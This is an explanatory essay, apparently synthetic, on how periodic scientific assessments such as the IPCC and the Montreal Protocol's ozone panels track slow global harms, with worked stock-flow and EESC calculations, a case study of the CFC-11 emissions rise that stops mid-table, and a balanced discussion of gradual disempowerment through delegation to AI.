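# Periodic scientific assessment of slow global harms: the IPCC, the ozone panels and the review of delegation to AI

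## Slow global harms, and what periodic review is meant to do

Periodic scientific assessment lets governments track problems that worsen gradually. At set intervals, a group of experts reviews the published evidence on a problem and reports its current state to the governments that requested the assessment. The two best-known examples are the expert panels of the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). In the newer global stocktake under the 2015 Paris Agreement, governments themselves review their collective progress. In 2025 the United Nations created a scientific panel on artificial intelligence. *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation* (Velasco, Fournier-Tombs and colleagues, 2025) notes that people often compare this panel with the IPCC.

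Ozone loss and climate change are *slow harms*. Each grows as something accumulates, and neither begins at a single moment. Some researchers think that gradually handing decisions to AI systems could turn out to be a slow harm too.

### Stocks and flows

A *stock* is an amount that exists at a given moment, such as the quantity of a gas in the atmosphere. A *flow* is an amount that enters or leaves the stock over a period, such as a year's emissions. If $S_t$ is the stock at the start of a year, $E_t$ the year's emissions and $r$ the share of the stock that natural processes remove each year, then

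$$S_{t+1} = S_t + E_t - rS_t.$$

The stock grows for as long as emissions exceed removal, whichever way emissions are heading.

This example uses an invented gas and illustrative numbers. The air holds 1,000 units, and nature removes 1% of what is there each year. Emissions are 50 units in the first year and fall by 5 units every year after that.

| Year | Emissions | Natural removal | Stock at year's end |
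|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 10.0 | 1,040 |
| 3 | 40 | 10.7 | 1,104 |
| 5 | 30 | 11.3 | 1,147 |
| 7 | 20 | 11.6 | 1,168 |
| 8 | 15 | 11.7 | 1,172 |
| 9 | 10 | 11.7 | 1,170 |

By year 5, emissions are 40% below their starting level, but the stock is still rising. The stock starts to fall only in year 9, when emissions drop below removal. If the damage depends on the stock, it has by then worsened for seven years in a row while emissions were cut every year. Even if all emissions had stopped at the end of year 8, the stock would have taken about 16 more years to return to 1,000.

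An official who watched only the emissions column could have reported good news every year. Each row of the table differs little from the one above it, so no single year would obviously have caused alarm.

### Waiting for an event, or working to a date

Many public procedures start with a *triggering event*, a discrete occurrence such as a plane crash, which leads to an investigation, or a cluster of infections, which leads to a search for the source. This is sensible when the harm is visible at once. It also saves effort, since nobody has to convene until there is something to examine.

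Slow harms do sometimes produce events. Clark, Mitchell and Cash (2006), in *Evaluating the Influence of Global Environmental Assessments*, observe that crises such as oil spills, and scientific surprises such as the discovery of the ozone hole, often lead policymakers to seek expert advice. But such surprises are unpredictable, and with a long-lived stock, an event dramatic enough to start a crisis procedure may come after most of the accumulation has happened.

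Clark and colleagues define an assessment as a formal effort to assemble selected knowledge and make it public in a form meant to be useful for decisions. Being public distinguishes it from the technical advice that a minister gets in private. A periodic assessment also follows a schedule, whether or not anything dramatic has occurred, mainly to secure attention. Decision makers have little time for any but the most pressing issues, and a slow harm is almost never the most pressing issue of the week, but a due date puts it on the agenda anyway.

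Repeated assessment also creates a shared baseline. When experts examine the same quantities every few years, governments that disagree about policy can at least argue from the same numbers and check whether those numbers have changed since the last report. Negotiators can schedule their meetings around the report so that they have the findings when they make decisions.

Periodic reviews do not compel anyone to act. A review held only every five years can also fall behind a problem that changes quickly.

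### Three regimes

The Montreal Protocol ties review most directly to decisions. Under *Article 6*, the treaty's member governments, known as the Parties, must assess its control measures "at least every four years", beginning in 1990, using the available scientific, environmental, technical and economic information. At least a year before each assessment, they convene panels of experts, who have a year to report to them through the treaty's secretariat. According to the United Nations Environment Programme's *The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel Primer*, the Parties endorsed the panels at their first meeting, in 1989, and there are now three. One covers the state of the ozone layer, another the effects of ozone loss on health and the environment, and the third substitutes, alternative technologies and their economics. Members of the third panel serve as individual experts and take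 no instructions from the governments that nominated them. Under its terms of reference, the panel also may not recommend policy.

UNEP and the World Meteorological Organization established the IPCC in 1988. According to the IPCC's *Timeline* (2023), its first report appeared in 1990, and the UN General Assembly noted the findings and decided to open negotiations on a climate convention. The IPCC describes itself as conducting no research and monitoring no climate data. Its experts review what others have produced. Its members are 195 governments, which take the main decisions about its work in plenary sessions and approve the short summaries of its reports line by line. So the IPCC answers to its member governments and is not an organ of the climate treaties. Clark and colleagues classed it among the bodies that become a main source of information for a negotiation they have no formal tie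 to.

Article 14 of the Paris Agreement, reproduced in the UNFCCC's *Global stocktake referred to in Article 14 of the Paris Agreement* (2023), requires the conference of the Parties to take stock of "collective progress" towards the agreement's goals, first in 2023 and then every five years unless the conference decides otherwise. (The UNFCCC is the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, the parent treaty that came out of the negotiations of the early 1990s.) The first round opened in Glasgow in 2021 and closed in the United Arab Emirates in 2023. The UNFCCC's *The First Global Stocktake* describes its three stages, in which information was collected, a technical assessment was made, and governments considered the results. The governments were therefore reviewing their own progress as a group.

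In both expert bodies, the people who assess the evidence do not set the rules. Velasco and colleagues trace this separation to an older body, a UN committee on the effects of atomic radiation that the General Assembly established in 1955. That committee evaluates the evidence and leaves safety standards to others, such as the International Atomic Energy Agency. Velasco and colleagues credit the separation with keeping the committee trusted through decades of geopolitical tension. That is plausible, although the history of one committee cannot show that the separation was the cause.

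### Salience, credibility and legitimacy

Even an assessment that arrives on time may have no effect. A group of researchers, many of them at Harvard, spent years comparing assessments that had influence with those that did not, and settled on three tests. *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (Cash, Clark and colleagues, 2002) sets them out most fully.

*Salience* is relevance to a choice that somebody faces. A farmer has much more use for a forecast of when the rains will come than for a forecast of total rainfall. The Global Biodiversity Assessment lacked salience for its main intended readers, the parties to the biodiversity treaty. They had little interest in the assessors' questions and largely ignored the answers.

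*Credibility* is whether users think the information is scientifically plausible and technically adequate. Most users cannot check the science themselves, so they look at who took part, which organisations backed the work, and whether those people were right last time.

*Legitimacy* is whether users think the process was fair and took account of their interests and circumstances. The early IPCC's legitimacy suffered when participants from developing countries began to question how few scientists and perspectives from their part of the world it included. A government that suspects others of using science to steer it has reason to discount even a sound report.

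All three are judgements that users make, so the same report can pass with one audience and fail with another. In the volume that Clark and colleagues introduce, for instance, Frank Biermann asks why global assessments of climate and biodiversity had so much less influence in India than in developed countries.

The group's later article, *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003), argues that efforts to bring science into policy are more likely to work when they raise all three at once. This is hard because the obvious ways of improving one can damage another. Involving officials helps the experts ask useful questions, but it can make the answers look political. Including more people to make the process fairer can make it less focused. One way to manage these conflicts is to do the tasks in turn. The US National Assessment of climate change, as Cash and colleagues describe it,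 began with regional groups of stakeholders who helped set the agenda, then moved to a narrower stage of expert analysis.

Clark and colleagues also started by studying the reports, but found that influence came mostly from the long process around them, in which scientists, officials and others argued and learned from one another. If so, that is a reason to repeat assessments, since a recurring process has time to build those relationships. Their advice to practitioners includes developing influence over time.

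The evidence for these claims consists of case studies. The book's stated purpose was to explore propositions, not to test hypotheses, and its editors treat the three tests as necessary for influence but not sufficient. Political context also matters. The reasoning can also become circular, because it is easy to decide afterwards that an ignored report must have lacked salience. The tests are better supported as a list of ways assessments can fail, because the cases include clear examples of such failures.

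### Delegation to AI and gradual disempowerment

*Delegation to AI* means the transfer of tasks and decisions from people and institutions to AI systems. A company might let software choose its suppliers, or a ministry might have an AI system draft its regulations. The extent of this delegation is hard to measure. No single instance looks like a catastrophe, but Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that many of them together could be one.

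Kulveit and colleagues begin by observing that economies, states and cultures currently serve people's wishes fairly well, but that nothing guarantees this. People keep these systems in line partly by explicit means, such as voting, striking, boycotting and choosing what to buy. They also have implicit influence, because institutions need people to work, think, pay taxes and fight, and so have to keep them reasonably healthy, educated and willing. Kulveit and colleagues consider this implicit influence more important, and easy to overlook because it has never been absent. In the United States, labour's share of national income has stayed near 60% for over a century, and consumer spending is around 70% of output. Firms cater to ordinary people because those people have money, which comes mainly from work that somebody needs done. Governments similarly depend on taxpayers, and on soldiers and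 officials who can refuse an order.

Each task that passes to a machine reduces that need a little. It also weakens the explicit channel, since a strike has little force against an employer who can run the business without the strikers. The closest historical parallel is the "rentier state", a government that lives on oil revenue or similar income. Such governments depend less on their citizens, and citizens who pay no tax take less part in politics. A state that lived mainly on taxes from AI profits would be similarly independent of its citizens.

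Competition is one reason people might let this go on, since a firm or country that insists on human decisions may lose ground to rivals that do not. People also stop training for work they expect machines to take over, which makes the handover harder to avoid. Remedies can also move the problem elsewhere. If a government taxes AI companies and distributes the money, citizens then depend on a state that no longer depends on them, and the companies can still spend their growing wealth on shaping law and public opinion.

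This process ends with people no longer able to command resources or influence outcomes, perhaps permanently. It can happen without any AI system seeking power or even malfunctioning. In the milder version, people stay rich and the economy booms, which would make the loss of influence harder to notice.

Each year's new delegation corresponds to the flow of the invented gas, and the accumulated dependence corresponds to its stock. The evidence for the argument is uneven. Rentier states provide evidence on one link, from weaker dependence on citizens to weaker responsiveness. The later links, in which losses in the economy, culture and politics reinforce one another until nobody can undo them, are a projection. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that many of these systems lack any outside reference point for measuring how well they serve people.

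People who welcome delegation argue from the same facts that delegating a task does not always mean losing influence, since getting things done through others is one of the main ways people exercise it. In their view, a hospital or household hands a task to a machine because the machine does it faster, more cheaply or better, and continues only while that is true. They add that people have long relied on calculators, autopilots and accountants, and have mostly gained time for other things. Anyone who dislikes the result can, on this view, change suppliers, restrict the system or take the work back, and a society can change the law.

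Part of this reply is plainly right. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), who study catastrophic risk and do not advocate delegation, accept in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that delegation alone does not amount to disempowerment, since people may keep effective decision rights, the option of replacing the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, raises a different objection. He argues that gradual scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse and show a society sliding towards disaster without meaningful opposition, whereas real societies interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back. He does not find this reassuring, because he expects reversals and sudden shifts, possibly with serious social conflict. But if he is right, a smooth drift is unlikely.

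The two sides disagree most sharply about whether delegation can be reversed, and the answer may depend on scale. One firm can usually take one task back. It is much less clear that it can after its rivals have automated, its experienced staff have left and nobody has trained successors. Kulveit and colleagues expect those who resist to lose out to those who do not. Choices that are each free, useful and reversible for the person making them can therefore add up to something that is very hard to reverse. Whether that is happening in a given field depends largely on the three conditions that Sienicki and Sienicki name. Whether those conditions hold is a matter of fact, and it can change from one year to the next.

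## How the ozone panels' assessments lead to tighter controls

Article 2(9) of the Montreal Protocol links the treaty's assessments to its controls. After the three panels report under Article 6, the Parties may use it to tighten the limits on any substance the treaty already covers. The new limits bind every Party, even one that voted against them. Largely because of this rule, people cite the ozone treaty as the case where regular scientific assessments changed policy, though scholars of the treaty disagree about how much credit the science deserves.

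### Adjustments and amendments

The treaty limits how much of each chemical a country may produce and consume. Its first targets were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were then common in refrigerators, foams and aerosol cans, and halons, which are bromine compounds used to put out fires. The 1987 text required industrialised countries to halve their CFC use by the end of the 1990s and to freeze halons at 1986 levels. Developing countries had ten more years to comply.

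A change to such limits is an *adjustment*. The Parties must receive a proposal at least six months before the meeting that will consider it, and at the meeting they must first try to reach consensus. If that fails, a two-thirds majority of those present and voting can adopt the adjustment, provided it includes a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others. Under the 1987 text, the two-thirds instead had to account for at least half of the Parties' total consumption, which favoured the biggest users, but the Parties changed this in 1990. An adjustment normally takes effect six months after the UN, as keeper of the treaty, notifies governments. No parliament has to ratify it, and a government that objects can avoid it only by leaving the treaty. The Parties have so far adopted every adjustment by consensus, although the possibility of a vote may make consensus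 easier to reach.

Adding a new chemical requires an *amendment* rather than an adjustment, and an amendment binds only the countries that ratify it. The Parties used both routes in London in 1990. The adjustments took effect for everyone in March 1991, while the amendment took effect in August 1992, and only for countries that had ratified it by then.

The latest amendment, adopted in Kigali, Rwanda, in 2016, covers hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced CFCs in cooling equipment and turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases. According to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026), the amendment needed 20 ratifications and entered into force at the start of 2019. By October 2026, 175 of the 198 Parties had ratified it. The other 23, whose delegates had also joined in adopting the HFC limits, were not bound by any under the treaty.

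Article 2(9) makes the assessments the basis for an adjustment, but the Parties are free to read a report and change nothing.

### The 2026 assessment, stage by stage

Each round starts with the Parties' questions. The Parties agreed on the questions for the previous round in Rome in November 2019, and the World Meteorological Organization's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2022) reproduces the list. WMO sponsors the scientific panel's reports together with UNEP. The Parties asked about the state and future of the ozone layer, newly detected substances, and how ozone would respond to schemes for cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight. They also reminded the panels of their standing duty to report important developments, which gives the panels a way to raise an urgent finding between rounds.

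About 230 scientists from 30 countries wrote and reviewed the 2022 report. Over 100 outside reviewers made more than 3,500 comments on the first drafts, and a review editor for each chapter checked that the authors had dealt with the comments.

The 2026 round followed a similar course, on a timetable published by NOAA, the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, one of whose scientists is a co-chair:

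| Stage | Planned date |
|---|---|
| Discussion paper circulates; lead authors chosen | 2024 |
| Rough first drafts due; lead authors meet in York | April 2025 |
| First outside review | September to October 2025 |
| Second full drafts due | January 2026 |
| Second outside review | April 2026 |
| Last date for journals to accept the papers cited | 1 June 2026 |
| Meeting in Geneva on the Executive Summary | 20–24 July 2026 |
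| Executive Summary goes to the treaty's secretariat | September 2026 |
| Full report goes to the secretariat | 31 December 2026 |

A study that a journal accepted in July 2026 would miss the June deadline for cited papers. It would normally have to wait about four years for the next full assessment, unless the panel thought it important enough to report separately.

The scientists agree the Executive Summary in Geneva. The 74 people at the equivalent meeting in 2022 were the steering committee, authors, review editors, reviewers and invited experts. They approved the text line by line, which governments do at the IPCC. The 2026 summary has been published and is 55 pages long. According to NOAA's page, the *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026) covers trends in ozone-depleting substances and HFCs, global and polar ozone, the links between ozone and climate, and the effects of injecting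 aerosols into the stratosphere. The full report is due at the end of December. In the last round, the Parties scheduled discussion of the panels' reports for the year after delivery, which would be 2027 if they follow the same schedule.

The 2022 assessment projected the recovery dates that people usually quote. If current policies stay in place, total ozone overhead should return to its 1980 level around 2040 for most of the world, 2045 in the Arctic and 2066 in the Antarctic. In 2022 ozone was recovering in the upper stratosphere and, with large swings from year to year, over the Antarctic. Evidence that total ozone had begun to recover elsewhere was weak, and the lower stratosphere showed no sign of recovery, although models predicted a little.

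The size of the Antarctic ozone hole in a single year is a poor guide to whether the treaty is working. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* (2025) reports that the 2025 hole averaged 18.7 million square kilometres at the height of the season, the fifth smallest since 1992. A year later the average was 25 million square kilometres, a third larger, and the hole ranked seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. NOAA (2026) attributed the change to an unusually large polar vortex, the ring of winds that traps very cold air over Antarctica, and its scientists still expected the ozone layer to recover later this century. The 2026 hole would have been up to about 3.5 million square kilometres larger if the air had contained as much chlorine and bromine as in 2000.

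### One number for many gases

Negotiators have to compare unlike things. One proposal might end the use of a fumigant two years early, while another might cut leaks of a solvent. The gases involved differ in how long they last, how much chlorine or bromine they carry and how readily they release it. *Equivalent effective stratospheric chlorine* (EESC) puts them on one scale. Paul Newman and colleagues set out the version below in *A new formulation of equivalent effective stratospheric chlorine* (2007), here slightly simplified:

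$$\mathrm{EESC}(t)=\sum_{\text{chlorine gases}} n_i\,f_i\,x_i(t-\Gamma)\;+\;\alpha\sum_{\text{bromine gases}} n_j\,f_j\,x_j(t-\Gamma)$$

- $x_i$ is the concentration of gas $i$ in the lower atmosphere, in parts per trillion.
- $\Gamma$ is the time that air takes to travel from there to the part of the stratosphere in question, about 3 years for middle latitudes and 5.5 for the poles. The full version averages over a range of travel times.
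- $n_i$ is the number of chlorine atoms in each molecule of the gas, or of bromine atoms in the second sum. A gas that contains both appears in both sums.
- $f_i$ is the fraction of the gas that has broken down by then and released its atoms.
- $\alpha$ is the number of chlorine atoms that it takes to destroy as much ozone as one bromine atom, about 60.

The next table applies the formula to middle latitudes, with release fractions from Newman and colleagues and concentrations rounded from levels around 2020.

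| Gas | Atoms per molecule | Fraction released | Concentration | Contribution to EESC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFC-11 | 3 chlorine | 0.47 | 220 | 310 |
| CFC-12 | 2 chlorine | 0.23 | 500 | 230 |
| Halon-1301 | 1 bromine (× 60) | 0.28 | 3.3 | 55 |

The halon is about 150 times scarcer than CFC-12 but contributes roughly a quarter as much. A ranking by tonnage would have put it near the bottom. CFC-12 contributes more over Antarctica because the air there has spent longer in the stratosphere, where sunlight has broken down more of the gas. Its release fraction there is 0.86, so the same 500 parts per trillion contribute 860.

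To compare two control schedules, the panel estimates the emissions that each would allow, including leaks from equipment already in use. It then calculates how much of each gas would remain in the air each year, much as with the invented gas in the previous section, and converts the result to EESC. Finally, it compares the schedules by the year in which EESC would fall back to its 1980 level under each.

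The 2022 assessment estimated that ending the remaining permitted use of the fumigant methyl bromide, on goods in quarantine or awaiting shipment, would bring the projected recovery year at middle latitudes forward by two years. Stopping leaks of *feedstocks*, chemicals that factories use up in making other chemicals, would bring it forward by almost four. Ministers with no training in chemistry can understand gains stated in years. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) covers the feedstock problem further.

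EESC tracks the chemicals that destroy ozone, but ozone levels also depend on greenhouse gases. Carbon dioxide cools the upper stratosphere, which slows ozone loss there, while nitrous oxide adds to the loss. EESC also leaves out very short-lived gases, which the treaty does not cover. According to NOAA's online edition of the 2022 assessment, chlorine in the lower atmosphere from controlled substances fell by about 15 parts per trillion a year between 2016 and 2020. Chlorine from short-lived gases, mostly industrial, rose by about 2 parts per trillion a year, offsetting about a seventh of that decline.

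### Four decisions and the reports before them

The chronology in the 2022 assessment lists six sets of adjustments and five amendments. Four meetings show how reports and decisions fit together.

| Meeting | Latest scientific assessment | Main decisions | Route |
|---|---|---|---|
| London, 1990 | 1989 | End CFCs and most halon use by 2000; add carbon tetrachloride and methyl chloroform | Adjustment and amendment |
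| Copenhagen, 1992 | 1991 | End halons by 1994 and CFCs by 1996; add methyl bromide and HCFCs | Adjustment and amendment |
| Montreal, 2007 | 2006 | End HCFCs in developing countries by 2030 instead of 2040, apart from a small servicing allowance | Adjustment |
| Kigali, 2016 | 2014 | Cut HFCs by 80–85% in stages, ending between 2036 and 2047 | Amendment |

(The London and Copenhagen dates are those for industrialised countries. HCFCs are hydrochlorofluorocarbons, weaker relatives of CFCs that served as temporary substitutes.)

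London is the clearest case. The 1989 assessment found that, even if every country obeyed the 1987 limits, chlorine in the atmosphere would at least double from about 3 parts per billion in the following century. To get rid of the Antarctic ozone hole, it would have to fall to about 2. The halving agreed in 1987 could not achieve that, and neither could any plan that left out carbon tetrachloride and methyl chloroform, two solvents not yet covered by the treaty. Negotiators used chlorine loading, a simpler forerunner of EESC, but the reasoning was the same. The technology panel reported at the same time that industry could cut the controlled CFCs by about 95% by 2000. The Parties agreed to phase out those CFCs by that year and added the two solvents to the treaty.

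The 1991 scientific assessment reported ozone losses over the middle latitudes of both hemispheres in spring and summer, when people spend more time in the sun. The technology panel now thought that industrialised countries could stop nearly all use of the controlled substances between 1995 and 1997. At Copenhagen in 1992, the Parties set 1996 as the phase-out date for CFCs. They also added methyl bromide to the controlled substances, after a separate report on it came out that year.

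The 2007 decision also followed a worse forecast. The 2006 assessment projected that EESC at middle latitudes would return to its 1980 level around 2049, about five years later than the 2002 assessment had projected, partly because expected emissions of an HCFC were higher. Climate policy was another reason to act, because HCFCs are also greenhouse gases.

Countries agreed at Kigali to control HFCs almost entirely to protect the climate, since HFCs do very little to ozone. Earlier assessments had shown HFCs building up quickly in the air, and the Ozone Secretariat estimates that their consumption was growing by 10–15% a year in 2016. Even so, the agreement took seven years to negotiate. World production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024.

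All four decisions came within two years of a scientific assessment, but this is weak evidence that the assessments led to them. A report appears every four years, so half of all years fall within two years after a report. The same chronology lists no adjustment or amendment in the two years after the assessments of 2002, 2010 and 2018. Methyl bromide is stronger evidence that an assessment may not lead to tighter controls. The 2022 assessment points out that earlier assessments had already reported the two-year gain from ending its quarantine and shipment uses, yet the Parties still allow them. The November 2026 meeting in Kigali produced 22 decisions, but the main outcomes in the Ozone Secretariat's summary concern money, data and the running of the treaty, and include no tighter limit.

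The timing therefore proves little. The contents of the London and Copenhagen reports are better evidence, because the Parties' choices matched the panels' findings, down to particular chemicals and dates.

### Was the ozone hole a triggering event?

People often describe the ozone treaty as a response to the ozone hole. If they are right, the treaty is a poor example of governments acting on a slow harm without a crisis.

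In May 1985 Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported in *Nature* that springtime ozone over their station at Halley Bay had fallen by more than a third since the early 1970s. Governments had signed the Vienna Convention, the framework treaty behind the Montreal Protocol, two months earlier, but the convention contained no controls. Serious bargaining over controls began only in December 1986, when every delegate already knew about the ozone hole.

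The negotiators had no explanation for the ozone hole, which their models had not predicted. Some scientists blamed chlorine, but others suspected changes in air circulation or the solar cycle. Richard Benedick, the chief US negotiator, recounts in *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991) that the delegates deliberately left the hole out of their discussions because it might have been an anomaly unrelated to CFCs. They argued instead over forecasts of gradual ozone loss worldwide. The aircraft expedition that linked the hole to chlorine was still under way when they signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, and its scientists announced their first results two weeks later.

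Benedick had helped to make the treaty and had reason to present it as an act of foresight. Karen Litfin, in *Ozone Discourses* (1994), doubts that an agreement to set the ozone hole aside could keep it out of people's minds. In her account, the hole changed what seemed reasonable and made precaution easier to defend, even though nobody could cite it as proof. This is hard to test, because such an influence leaves little trace in the record of a negotiation. But it is quite believable, since news reports about the hole were reaching the ministers who were deciding how far to compromise.

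The terms of the 1987 deal give some support to Benedick. The United States had sought an eventual cut of about 95%, the European Community had initially favoured something close to a freeze, and they agreed on a 50% cut. That looks like ordinary bargaining over an uncertain forecast. The deep cuts came after March 1988, when an international panel on ozone trends concluded that CFCs were very probably the main cause of the ozone hole and that ozone had also declined over the northern middle latitudes. From then on the hole was openly part of the case for controls, and the 1989 assessment used the hole's disappearance as a target.

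The claim that ozone had no triggering event is narrowly true of the 1987 treaty but misleading about what followed. The ozone hole set off no crisis procedure, and it was hardly a single event, since it had deepened over several springs before anyone reported it. Scientists found it because the station at Halley Bay had been making the same routine measurement since the 1950s. But the hole gave people a way to picture a slow harm, and it grew alarming within a few years. Without it, the Parties might still have tightened the controls, but probably later.

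### Science, substitutes and cost

Peter Haas gives scientists the leading role. In *Banning Chlorofluorocarbons* (1992), he describes an *epistemic community*, a network of atmospheric scientists and sympathetic officials who shared an understanding of the problem and whose positions let them press it on governments, especially in Washington and at UNEP. Benedick also treats science as central, but he gives large roles to diplomacy, public opinion and American leadership.

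Other accounts look at who stood to gain from the controls. DuPont, the largest maker of CFCs, had shelved most of its research on substitutes around 1980, when regulation seemed unlikely, and resumed it in 1986. James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe argue in *There's Money in the Air* (1997) that the company came to see international controls as a business opportunity. CFCs were cheap and many firms made them. Fewer firms could make the substitutes, which would be more expensive and would sell only if governments restricted CFCs.

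Cass Sunstein argues in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007) that the Montreal Protocol on ozone and the Kyoto Protocol on climate change had such different results because of their costs and benefits to individual nations. He cites US government estimates that the Montreal Protocol would bring the country about $3.6 trillion in benefits over the long run, mostly from avoided skin cancer deaths, at a cost of $21 billion. Even acting alone, the United States would have gained well over $1 trillion. On his figures, the Kyoto Protocol would have cost the country far more than it gained, and it stayed out. Scientists had assessed both problems extensively, so in his view the assessments cannot explain the difference.

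This is a serious challenge to anyone who hopes to copy the ozone panels, but it does not show that the panels were unimportant. The trillions in Sunstein's comparison come from estimates of how much ozone CFCs would destroy and how many cancers would follow, and a government that distrusted the science would have had no reason to believe them. The business explanation is also incomplete. In early March 1988 DuPont's chairman told US senators that the evidence did not justify a dramatic cut in CFCs. Less than three weeks later, after the trends panel had reported, the company announced that it would stop making them. Its commercial interests can hardly have changed that much in a month, although stricter regulation had certainly become more likely.

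Substitutes also depended on the controls. Edward Parson argues in *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003) that firms found many alternatives only after 1987, once they knew that limits were coming and their engineers began to search seriously. Electronics makers had cleaned circuit boards with a CFC solvent and considered it essential. Many found that they could use water, or change the soldering so that the boards needed no cleaning. The technology panel spread such discoveries among firms and reported them to the Parties, who then felt able to set earlier deadlines. The earlier deadlines gave more firms a reason to look for substitutes. Parson thinks this cycle, more than the atmospheric science, explains why the controls tightened so fast after 1987.

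Parson's account fits the London and Copenhagen decisions best. The scientific panel showed how far the cuts had to go, and the Parties chose dates very close to the technology panel's estimates. The account also helps explain the Kigali decision, where ozone science gave hardly any reason to act but substitutes existed for many uses of HFCs. Money also mattered. In 1990 the Parties created a fund to pay developing countries' extra costs, and without it China and India would probably have stayed out. In November 2026 the Parties agreed on $695 million for the fund for 2027–2029, of which $360 million is new. Trade rules added pressure, since Parties may not trade controlled substances with countries outside the treaty.

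All this suggests that assessments can achieve only a modest amount on their own. Governments learned from them which chemicals mattered and how much to cut. They usually acted on this when an affordable substitute was available, but often granted an exemption if there was no substitute.

### Industry experts on the technology panel

Most of the people who know whether a factory can do without a solvent work for companies that make or use solvents. The technology panel has relied on such people from the start, both as members and on its technical committees. A production engineer could say whether a replacement had worked in recent use, on what equipment and at what cost, while an academic chemist could say only that it ought to work.

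An employer's interests may bias the advice that panel members give. A firm that depends on a chemical may want the panel to find that no alternative exists, while a rival with a patented alternative wants the opposite. Either firm could also learn something useful about its competitors. The problem became especially awkward with methyl bromide. Governments could request exemptions after the 2005 phase-out date in industrialised countries, and a committee with members close to the farming and fumigation trades had to judge whether growers really needed the chemical.

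The panel has some defences besides its members' status as individual experts. In 2012 the Parties adopted rules that require members to disclose their interests and stay out of some discussions. Parson puts more weight on the mix of people taking part. An engineer who exaggerates the difficulty of a change does so in front of others who may already have made it, and whose companies may be selling the result.

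That protection works well against a single firm but less well against a whole industry. If every company in a sector prefers the same answer, no panel member has a commercial reason to object. CFC makers had more interest in HFCs, which they could produce and sell, than in hydrocarbons such as isobutane, which anyone can buy. Hydrocarbons now cool most new household refrigerators in much of the world. They are flammable, and the safety concerns were real, so blaming the panel for the spread of HFCs would be too simple. Still, the world replaced CFCs with another family of greenhouse gases and had to negotiate a second phase-down to deal with them.

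Between 1989 and 1991 the panel's estimates of what firms could achieve kept rising, and the cuts went ahead roughly on schedule, which suggests that industry members did not mainly slow things down. Technology was changing fast in those years, and many companies were competing to supply alternatives. The remaining uses are smaller and more specialised, so fewer outsiders can now contradict a claim that a chemical is indispensable. At their November 2026 meeting the Parties cut reporting by the committees on methyl bromide and on foams to once every two years, unless the Parties need something sooner. This saves money and experts' time, but a mistaken judgement about what industry can do may now stand for longer before anyone has to defend it.

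## Checking national reports against the atmosphere

The Parties to the Montreal Protocol rely on each government's own annual report of what it produced and consumed to know whether the country is keeping to its limits. A government may not know about a secret factory, or may prefer not to mention it. But much of the gas such a factory makes eventually escapes into the air, which scientists sample all over the world.

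A *bottom-up* estimate of emissions is based on what countries and firms report about how much of a chemical they made, what they used it for and how fast each use leaks. A *top-down* estimate works back from measurements of the air to the emissions that would explain them. The two rely on largely separate data, so a big gap between them means that a report, an assumption about leaks or a model of the atmosphere is wrong. Delegation to AI has no obvious equivalent of this outside check.

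### From the air back to the emissions

Call the total mass of a gas in the atmosphere its *burden*, $B$. The gas's *lifetime*, $\tau$, is the burden divided by the amount that natural processes destroy in a year, so the yearly loss is $B/\tau$. With $E$ for emissions, the stock equation from the first section becomes:

$$\frac{dB}{dt} = E - \frac{B}{\tau}$$

Scientists can measure the burden and how fast it is changing, and they have estimates of the lifetime. They cannot observe the world's emissions directly, so they rearrange the equation to find them:

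$$E = \frac{dB}{dt} + \frac{B}{\tau}$$

CFC-11, which manufacturers used mainly to make insulating foam, suits this method because it has no natural source. Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018), in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, used a lifetime of 57.5 years. At that lifetime, natural processes remove 1/57.5, or 1.74%, of the CFC-11 in the atmosphere each year, so the total would have fallen at about that rate if all emissions had stopped.

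Between 2002 and 2012 it fell by 0.85% a year, so emissions must have been replacing the other 0.89%. From mid-2015 to mid-2017 it fell by 0.4% a year, so emissions were replacing 1.34%. The next table repeats the calculation with a lifetime of 52 years, the best estimate in the ozone panel's 2014 assessment.

| Share of the CFC-11 burden, per year | Lifetime 57.5 years | Lifetime 52 years |
|---|---|---|
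| Natural removal | 1.74% | 1.92% |
| Emissions, 2002–2012 | 0.89% | 1.07% |
| Emissions, mid-2015 to mid-2017 | 1.34% | 1.52% |
| Increase in emissions | 0.45 points | 0.45 points |

The choice of lifetime changes the estimated level of emissions by up to a fifth but does not change the increase in the last row, so scientists can be fairly sure that emissions rose while still being unsure how large they were.

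The burden shrank by about 6% between the two periods, so the rise in tonnes is slightly smaller than the table suggests, at roughly 33–41%. Montzka and colleagues estimated a rise of 25%, plus or minus 13 percentage points (uncertainties here are one standard deviation unless stated otherwise). They averaged over slightly different years and used a model with three boxes: the lower atmosphere of each hemisphere, and the stratosphere, where sunlight destroys the gas. The single-box model used here illustrates the reasoning but is too crude to give the final figure.

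The amount of CFC-11 in the air kept falling even while emissions rose, so anyone who checked only whether the amount was falling would have missed the increase in emissions. This is the reverse of the first section's example, in which the amount in the air kept rising for years while emissions fell.

### The rise in CFC-11 emissions

The Parties had agreed to end CFC production worldwide by 2010, and the figures that governments reported were close to zero well before then. Montzka and colleagues set those figures beside the emissions they had calculated from the air, shown here in thousands of tonnes:

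| Year | Emissions, from air measurements | Production, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 104 | 100 |
| 2002 | 54 | 32 |
| 2007 | 52 | 3 |
| 2012 | 51 | 0.3 |
| 2014 | 69 | 0.1 |

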